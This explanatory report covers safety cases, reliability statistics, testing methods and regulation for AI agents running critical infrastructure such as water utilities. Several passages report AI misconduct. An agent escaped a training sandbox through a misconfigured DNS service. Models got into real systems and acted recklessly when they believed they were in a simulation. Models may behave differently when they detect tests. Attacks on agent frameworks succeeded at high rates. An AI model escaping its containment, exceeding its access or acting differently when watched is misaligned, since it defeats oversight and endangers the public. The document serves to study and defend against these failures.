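Critics say safety cases turn into paperwork. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had been a box-ticking exercise. It left about 40% of the hazards open, and many people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An operator could easily make the same assumption about an agent with a good record.

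Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's hazards existed whether or not anyone wrote them down, and that a properly done case would have exposed them. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how to get people to do the work properly. It probably helps to keep the case short enough for control-room staff to read, and to have it signed by someone who can refuse deployment and would have to answer for a failure.

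Another objection, from Leveson, is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in STPA. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on methods for safety cases, have proposed that authors record the doubts that could defeat each claim and how they resolved them. A utility could do both by having a second team try to refute the case and rewarding it for the flaws it finds. The second team needs access to the plant, since a reviewer with only the documents would probably have missed the mismatch between the pump and the evening peak.

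Neither remedy deals fully with hazards that nobody foresees. Leveson and Thomas write that the list of four kinds of unsafe action is provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each would be unsafe, and these may lie outside the system they are studying. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device disabled them on board, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived.

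In September 2026, OpenAI had a similar surprise when an agent got around the internet block on its training systems. The agent used a misconfigured DNS service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have been wrong. Monitoring detected the failure, but the delay in stopping the job showed that the response after detection needed work.

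The usual reply is to write down the case's assumptions and monitor whether they stay true. The pump agent's case assumes, for example, that evening demand stays below 80 litres a second. If a new housing estate pushes it to 90, the tank will lose 324,000 litres during the peak instead of 216,000, and the PLC's starting level will be too low. The utility should therefore suspend the agent's permission when demand passes 80, without waiting for the tank to run low. This works for assumptions that someone has noticed and can measure. For the rest, the utility has to limit how much harm the agent could do before people could stop it.

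## How much assurance testing and trial operation can give

An operator can run the agent and watch for hazards that no analyst thought of. The invented water utility might run its pump agent for months without an incident and conclude that the agent is safe. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how many separate chances the agent had to fail.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the agent fails with probability p each time the utility needs it, and that one occasion tells nothing about the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate that still fits a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

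(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the trial without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but n successes are not enough to show that.

To claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands, the utility needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the agent fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the utility needs about 47,000 demands. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead. To claim at most one failure in ten million hours, they need 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a single unit. A British designer may claim one failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, and even that takes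 34 years to show with a single unit.

An agent that makes a decision every five minutes makes 30,000 in 104 days, but nearly all of them are easy. If the utility has six burst mains a year, it would need 5,000 years to see how the agent copes with 30,000 of them. After two years in which the agent handled all 12 bursts well, the utility could use the exact formula to rule out only failure rates above 22%.

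A clean record is also weaker evidence if monitoring misses failures. If monitoring catches half of the agent's failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed one. The company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into real systems, and found three incidents. That scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

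### Two papers from 1993

Safety engineers worked out long ago what this arithmetic means for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing, so waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

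Finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement, gives little more assurance. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after they had removed six. At that rate of improvement, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

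Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare and each repair improves the program less. In one military-style command system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

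The software may have been extremely reliable, but nobody could have shown that by testing alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year trial shrinks to 1.3 years. A language-model agent is much slower, but at 30 seconds a case, ten copies could get through 30,000 simulated cases in about 25 hours, so a modest budget is enough to test for a failure rate of one in 10,000. The hard parts are making the cases realistic and judging whether each answer was right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality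 of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic than the 1993 papers and argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Claiming less, and sharing the burden

The most useful response to the limits of testing is to make narrower claims about dependability. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim has to state exactly what it covers. An operator can then work out the minimum that must be shown about the agent itself.

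To show with the whole system in live operation that excess pressure bursts a main at most once in 1,000 years, the utility would need 3,000 clean years. But its pressure trip splits that target into two smaller claims: the trip fails at most one time in 200, and the agent and the ordinary controls let the pressure rise too far at most once in five years. The utility can support those with

3 × 200 = 600 clean tests of the trip, and

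3 × 5 = 15 clean years with the agent.

Engineers can do the 600 tests on a bench. Together, the two clean records support the 1,000-year target with more than 95% confidence. If excess pressure burst a main more often than the target allows, the chance of passing both trials would be at most about 0.25%. This calculation assumes that the trip and the agent's controls fail independently, so the utility also needs evidence that no common cause can disable both.

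Fifteen years is still too long for a trial, but fifteen utilities running the agent at the same time could gather that much experience in one year. Reliability records for aircraft fleets and pump models are built by pooling experience in this way. Pooling works less well for software, because its reliability depends on where it runs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the difference in "stress" between two sites. Utilities that pool their records need the same version of the agent, the same tools and reasonably similar networks. They also need every utility to report failures. If one abandons its agent after it performs badly and stops sending data, the pooled record will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

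### Why agents strain the assumptions

Classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition doesn't transfer easily to agents built on language models. The definition requires a clear account of what counts as a failure, a known mix of demands and defined limits on operating conditions. But an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing.

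A pump agent with one narrow tool is easier to test because the utility can define failure as the tank dropping below its reserve, and it has years of demand records. Once the agent also reads contractors' emails, the mix of inputs it must handle becomes open-ended again.

Trials are also less independent than they look. The agent makes 288 decisions a day, but on a mild Tuesday they are nearly the same decision 288 times. Suppose that the correlation between outcomes on the same day is 0.1. As a rough correction, the 30,000 decisions are then worth

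30,000 / (1 + 287 × 0.1) ≈ 1,000 independent ones,

and the limit on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 340.

Updates also limit how much evidence a utility can gather about any one version of the agent. If the vendor changes the model every month, each version makes only about 8,600 decisions, which supports a claim of one failure in about 2,900 even if every decision counts as independent. Running the agent for ten years would not support a stronger claim unless evidence from earlier versions carried over. Some of it probably does, but nobody has a good way to say how much. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem with ordinary bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in the changed program except to run it for a long time again.

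Finally, a failure rate measured in trials applies only if inputs aren't chosen to make the agent fail, and an attacker chooses the worst input available. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked four widely used agent frameworks in isolated test environments. They succeeded 93.9% of the time on average when they controlled both the user's messages and some of the tools' results. Thirty thousand days without a failure on untampered data would not have shown how often such attacks succeed.

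### Average success and reliability

Most tests of AI agents report the share of tasks that an agent completes. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts sounds dependable, but if each attempt is independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

For a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would have to succeed 98.7% of the time.

Two very different agents can also have the same average success rate. One might fail on a random tenth of its attempts, while the other handles nine kinds of task perfectly and always fails on a tenth kind. An operator can keep the second agent away from the tasks it can't do, but the first might fail on any task. Real agents fall somewhere between. When the company Sierra introduced a customer-service test called τ-bench in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only a little under a quarter of them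 on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research and file-handling tasks from a test called GAIA, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. To score consistency, the researchers took the share s of successful runs on each task and averaged

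(2s − 1)²

over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1 for it. One that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Order matters when operating a pump, because it is safe to open a valve before starting the pump but may be unsafe to open it afterward.

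Recent models' stated confidence did match their actual success rates more closely than before, and they broke the airline's rules less often. But on GAIA, their stated confidence had not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models it was worse. An operator who wants an agent to call for help when it is likely to be wrong needs confidence scores that make this distinction. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

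The researchers left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to live work, and require higher levels for agents that act without review.

The study has limits that matter to a utility. It used two tests and one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. For any single task, five clean runs rule out only failure rates above 45%, although the pattern across nearly 200 tasks is much better supported. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so this study used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks included, agents looked less accurate and more overconfident than they were.

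Evidence from IT operations, the work closest to what infrastructure agents do today, is thinner. IBM's ITBench, published in February 2025, tested agents on diagnosing and repairing faults in a realistic computing environment, and they resolved 13.8% of those incidents. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to current agents. Bilal and colleagues warn that a benchmark score of this kind can show that a model performs a task, but not that it is safe to deploy. Similarly, a configuration checker's good record isn't evidence that an agent has ever worked with it successfully. They would score the whole job, including whether the agent kept to policy, how it recovered from a failed step and how often a person had to intervene.

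### When a model recognises a test

The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent behaves in a trial as it will in service. A conventional controller can't change its behavior because it is being tested, but a language model may pick up signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. More trials don't help, because 30,000 clean tests put a limit only on the failure rate in tests, which may differ from the rate in live operation.

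A model might behave more carefully in a test because it suspects that someone is grading it, or less carefully because it thinks the systems aren't real. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, and several acted more recklessly than they might have if they had known the systems were real.

Developers don't know how much evaluation awareness affects their test results. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

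A utility can reduce the clues that an agent is being tested. A replay of real readings looks much more like real work than a simulated plant with round numbers and a tank called "Test 1". Shadow mode hides the test better still, but an agent that orders a pump to start and then sees no change in flow could notice that nobody is carrying out its commands. The utility can also keep a second copy of the agent in shadow mode after the first goes live, and compare the two. If their decisions start to differ on the same data, write access may have changed the live agent's behaviour.

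### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

The August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. Misalignment here means pursuing aims or taking actions that a model's developers didn't intend. The argument depends on three claims: the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds of misalignment.

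In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

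The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's review.

An infrastructure operator can infer that, in mid-2026, informed outsiders thought these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through their own misaligned behaviour. The finding provides little evidence about the next model, because reassurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens with every release, and the report warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The finding also covers only one developer.

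A model with no hidden aims can still misjudge a tank's level or drain a reservoir by mistake. Neither document gives a failure rate for such mistakes, so the operator has to measure it on its own plant.

### Simulators, shadow mode, fault injection and live trials

The main ways of testing an agent differ in how many trials they provide and how closely those trials resemble real service.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
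|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How the agent handles hundreds of rare or dangerous events, and what its actions lead to | Anything the simulator's builders left out, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather |
| Shadow mode | Mistakes that real, messy data provokes, and disagreements with staff | What would have happened if the agent's commands had taken effect |
| Fault injection | Whether the agent notices a chosen fault, copes with it or calls for help | Faults that nobody chose, and how often any fault occurs |
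| Limited live trial | How equipment, customers and staff respond to the agent | Rare events, because the trial is too short to contain many |

In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of their agents' tool calls fail with errors such as timeouts and rejected logins, and most models performed almost as well as without the faults. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused some models more trouble, which is a reason for a utility to test an agent with tickets as contractors really write them. The good result on faults is less reassuring because an agent receives an error when a call fails. A gauge stuck at yesterday's level still returns a plausible number, so engineers should inject false readings as well as missing ones.

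Whichever test method they use, engineers should score the agent by what happened to the plant. Feng and colleagues judged their tests by the final state of the files and accounts and by records of the tool calls, and ignored the agent's own report of whether it had succeeded.

The methods are most useful together, because one can supply the number that another lacks. Live records show that the utility has about six burst mains a year. A simulator can supply 600 varied bursts, and if the agent handles them all, it fails in at most one burst in 200. That gives

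6 × 1/200 = 0.03 failures a year,

or about one in 33 years. The live record of 12 bursts, with its limit of 22%, could only have ruled out more than 1.3 failures a year.

The better figure is only as reliable as the simulator, which the utility can check against the 12 real bursts. It can replay each burst in the simulator and compare the predicted tank levels and pressures with what its gauges recorded. If the predictions match the recordings, the 600 simulated cases deserve some weight. If a real burst drained a tank in two hours and the simulator predicted five, the utility should fix the simulator and rerun all 600 cases before it promotes the agent.

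## What governments require and who answers for a failure

An operator that tests its agent this carefully mostly does so by choice. Governments have published plenty of advice on AI in critical infrastructure, but most of the rules that bind operators predate AI agents and don't mention them. A regulator can't fine an operator just for ignoring advice, but the advice may still matter in court, where a lawyer can use it to show what a careful operator would have done.

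### Advice on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in OT. Under its four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, consider whether AI suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies use a hypothetical company to show how an operator might judge whether AI suits a job. The company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and it sets its requirements before buying anything: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, few false alarms, and use of no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. Having these requirements in writing would make it harder for an enthusiastic project team to call a disappointing trial a success.

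Some control equipment now comes with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that require the vendor to disclose its AI features and where the models run. The vendor should also warn operators if it finds the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action, and operators should be able to switch the AI features off.

CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network. A computer at the plant sends copies of its readings to the AI system, which has no standing access to the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI system can then see the readings but has no path to the pumps. This suits a forecasting tool, but an agent that sets a pump's flow also has to send set points back to the plant. A person would have to enter them, or a guarded program would have to check each one before passing it on. The agencies also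 advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop.

The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. The agencies don't define a safety decision. Stopping a pump at its pressure limit clearly is one, but leaving a pump off overnight can look like a decision about electricity costs even though the tank could run dry. An operator could settle the question by treating every command that its STPA tables link to a hazard as a safety decision.

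### Advice on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners published guidance on AI agents in IT systems generally. The guidance groups the agents' risks into five classes.

| Class of risk | How it can arise | Some of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | Give each agent its own identity and credentials that expire |
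| Design and configuration | Software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up | Check them again at every request |
| Behaviour | An agent takes a harmful shortcut or misreads an instruction | Test for shortcuts and write explicit prohibitions |
| Structural | Agents keep handing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs out of capacity | Isolate agents and limit the resources they can use |
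| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which caused it | Keep one log of all their exchanges and name who is responsible for errors |

The agencies recommend phased deployment, which is the basis of the promotion rule described earlier. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Until standards mature, the agencies want operators to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

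The guidance advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which conflicts with its opening remark that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Read strictly, the advice would rule out some of those existing uses.

The two statements may be compatible, because an agent can do a low-risk task for a critical service, such as summarising maintenance records at a power station. But a task can become riskier as people come to depend on it, as happened with the planning agent at the invented water utility.

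The rest of the guidance suggests the agencies don't expect operators to keep to the limit. They recommend extra credentials for high-impact actions and, for high-stakes ones, agreement among several agents plus a person's approval. That advice would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work. In their conclusion, the agencies also soften the limit by advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. This supports treating the limit as a default that an operator can depart from with a documented reason. A regulator could hardly enforce the limit as written, because the agencies leave each organisation to rate its own actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

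### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, usually the system's maker, must document the system, manage its risks throughout its life, and build in logging and human oversight. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep logs for at least six months. If a high-risk system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

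These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, but operators should confirm the date in the current text of the Act. A system already on the market before the start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

The category may be narrower than it sounds. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. An agent that stops a pump when the pressure gets too high would probably qualify, but one that schedules all the pumps to save electricity might not, although it could do more damage. But the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health or property, which favours a wider reading.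 A utility that follows the American and Australian advice to keep agents out of safety functions may also have a better argument that its agent isn't high-risk.

An operator can also take on the provider's duties by accident. If the utility buys a general-purpose office agent and uses it for a high-risk job the vendor never intended, the Act treats the utility as the provider.

Two other EU laws apply whatever kind of software an operator uses. NIS2, a directive on network security, covers most medium and large companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and telecoms. These companies have to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Senior managers have to approve the security measures and can be held liable for breaches of the directive, so a utility's directors have a personal reason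 to ask what an agent can access.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. A bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers, put certain terms into their contracts, and plan how it would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. The bank stays fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, even if a supplier fails. DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The exit-plan rule comes close to requiring the withdrawal test, but an auditor can accept a written plan that nobody has timed.

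### Binding rules in the United States

The United States has no general law on AI in critical infrastructure. Its strongest technical rules cover electricity and were a response to the 2003 blackout. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, and companies that break them can now face penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

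The cybersecurity standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. They require grid companies to control access, track changes to software and manage supplier risks. An agent that can switch transmission lines would come under these rules even though they don't mention AI. An agent that plans next month's maintenance probably wouldn't, even if the company depends on it heavily. Local distribution networks are mostly outside the standards too.

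Water utilities face much weaker rules. A 2018 law requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after several states and industry groups sued.

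NIST publishes "profiles" that adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to particular uses. It released one for generative AI in 2024. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, an early step towards more non-binding advice.

| Document | Who it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and operators of AI safety components | Binding; start postponed to 2 December 2027 under the May 2026 agreement |
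| NIS2 | Most medium and large infrastructure companies in the EU | Binding through national laws, which were due by October 2024 |
| DORA | EU financial firms and their most important technology suppliers | Binding since 17 January 2025 |
| NERC reliability standards | Companies that own or run the US high-voltage grid | Binding |
| NIST's AI framework and profiles | Anyone | Voluntary |
| December 2025 guidance on AI in OT | Infrastructure operators | Voluntary |
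| May 2026 guidance on agents | Developers, vendors and operators | Voluntary |

Stricter rules are hard to write partly because regulators have few suitable standards to refer to. According to CISA, current international AI standards are mostly designed for IT, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that OT demands.

### One failed action, four companies

Suppose a repair crew closes a valve and emails the water utility. The agent misreads the email and runs pump 4 against the valve. The pressure trip fails, a main bursts, and water floods a row of shops and houses. Four companies had some control over what happened.

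| Company | What it controlled | A mistake it might have made |
|---|---|---|
| The utility, as operator | The agent's permissions, the safeguards and the fallback | Skipped the regular test of the pressure trip |
| The integrator that installed the agent | The connections between the agent and the plant | Left valve positions out of the agent's data |
| The agent's vendor | Its instructions, tools and updates | Released a new version without testing it on real emails |
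| The model's provider | The underlying model | Released a model that misreads short messages more often |

The owners of the flooded buildings will probably claim against the utility, which owns the main. Whether they have to prove carelessness depends on local law. The utility can then try to recover its losses from the integrator and the vendor, but it may have no contract with the model's provider.

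Contracts for software often cap what the supplier has to pay, for example at a year's fees. Suppose the flood costs the utility $10 million, the integrator's cap is $500,000 and the vendor's is $200,000. Even if the utility wins everything that its contracts allow, it recovers

$700,000 / $10,000,000 = 7%.

The utility has to pay the other $9.3 million itself or through insurance. The vendor might recover something from the model's provider, subject to another cap, but the utility wouldn't receive that money.

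The model's provider may thus have the most control over how the agent reads an email and the least to lose if the agent gets it wrong. This is less unfair than it looks, because the provider can't know about the valve and may have earned only a few cents from the task. If it had to insure every customer's water mains, it would charge far more or refuse to serve utilities. The utility is the only one of the four that can make sure the trip works.

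EU law gives householders another way to claim. Under a new product liability directive, software counts as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective agent floods someone's home, they can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive doesn't cover the utility's own losses or damage to property used only for business, so it wouldn't help the shops. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

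CISA advises operators to agree beforehand on roles with the AI system's maker, the equipment supplier and the integrator. ASD's ACSC recommends that an operator's policies state who is legally accountable for its agents. A policy doesn't bind the other companies, so the operator's contracts with them have to include the same terms. The utility may also be unable to prove which company made the mistake unless it has kept the email, the model's version number and the command that reached the pump.

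### Delta against CrowdStrike

The best-known test of these contracts followed the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines said the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, although it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike over a computer outage go ahead. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta can try to prove gross negligence, a much more serious failing than an ordinary mistake. The claim matters because courts are often less willing to let a contract limit damages for gross negligence.

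The court also allowed Delta to pursue a claim of computer trespass, finding its allegations of unauthorised access sufficient to continue. CrowdStrike had argued that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation. An operator buying an agent could avoid this dispute with a contract that lists which kinds of update the vendor may send, including data files and instructions, and when it may send them.

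CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed a fraud claim over statements made before the companies signed their June 2022 agreement. Delta had already withdrawn claims about product liability and unfair business practices.

Delta's remaining claims could still be worth little. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer has said that Delta would get single-digit millions of dollars at most. An award of $5 million would be 1% of Delta's net loss of $500 million. The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because it only let the claims proceed, and a Georgia court can't dismiss a claim at that stage unless the claim is certain to fail.

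When CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter ending in April 2026, the case was still in discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence. The company said it could not estimate its possible losses from the various claims.

People without a contract have done worse so far. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance, but a federal court dismissed the case in June 2025. Their appeal was pending in March 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. The court relied on a federal law specific to airlines, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a water utility's customer could sue the vendor of an AI agent. Investors also sued and lost. The US transport department classed the flight disruptions as "controllable", which made Delta responsible for them, according to the encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*.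 iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported that the government has since closed its investigation of Delta.

From the outage to April 2026, CrowdStrike recorded about $196 million in related expenses after insurance, much of it for lawyers and advisers. That is less than 4% of the $5.4 billion that the outage cost large US companies, by one estimate. CrowdStrike also gave customers special deals and offered some of them settlements, which it describes as immaterial to its finances and fully covered by insurance.

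An operator's own insurance may not fill the gap. In July 2026, two years after the same outage, United Airlines was still disputing who should pay for it. A cyber insurer told a court that month that it owed the airline nothing because third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If the insurer is right, United recovered its losses without a judgment against CrowdStrike.

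### Whether the rules should be stricter

If suppliers pay only a small part of the damage, lawsuits give them a weak incentive to prevent it, which is one argument for rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Pendleton and colleagues argue more broadly for acting early. They propose applying to AI what operators have learned from earlier technologies, and address their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations. In their view, few guardrails exist for the most acute risks, and "antiregulation reflexes" in the United States get in the way, even though some leading AI companies have suggested more oversight.

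Opponents of stricter rules can point to the cost. A large bank can pay for a compliance department, but a small water utility might have to choose between an auditor and a second pump operator. Supporters can reply that rules don't have to treat every agent alike, so an agent that drafts letters would need far less scrutiny than one that can open a dam gate. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* offers a way to decide which cybersecurity measures should come first if Congress chooses to regulate. Someone would still have to classify each agent and reclassify it when its job changes.

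Delay is a more serious problem. If a regulator needed six months to approve each new version of an agent, operators would be stuck with old models and known security flaws. A regulator could allow urgent patches immediately and require full approval only for new powers, such as write access to another set of pumps. This works if the vendor keeps patches separate from other changes, which regulators could also require.

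Rules can also cost safety if they hold back an agent that is better than what it replaces. Suppose that agents would prevent ten burst mains a year across a country, and that a new rule delays them by two years. The delay then causes 20 bursts that the agents would have prevented. Now suppose that a fault shared by all the agents could burst 1,000 mains at once. To make up for the delay, the rule has to lower the chance of such a fault, over the whole time the agents are in use, by more than

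20 / 1,000 = 2 percentage points.

Supporters of the rule would say a careful review could easily achieve that, and opponents would say the chance was never as high as 2%. Neither side can prove its claim from the testing so far, because shared faults are too rare to measure in a trial.

The easiest duties to defend are those that would be useful whichever side is right. A regulator could require operators to report serious agent failures, show that they can stop an agent without its cooperation, and hold a timed drill once a year in which staff take over from the agent. These duties wouldn't depend on a particular AI technology, need a new technical standard, or delay an agent that works well. They would take staff time, which is scarcest at small utilities, so a government that wants the drills may have to help pay for them.
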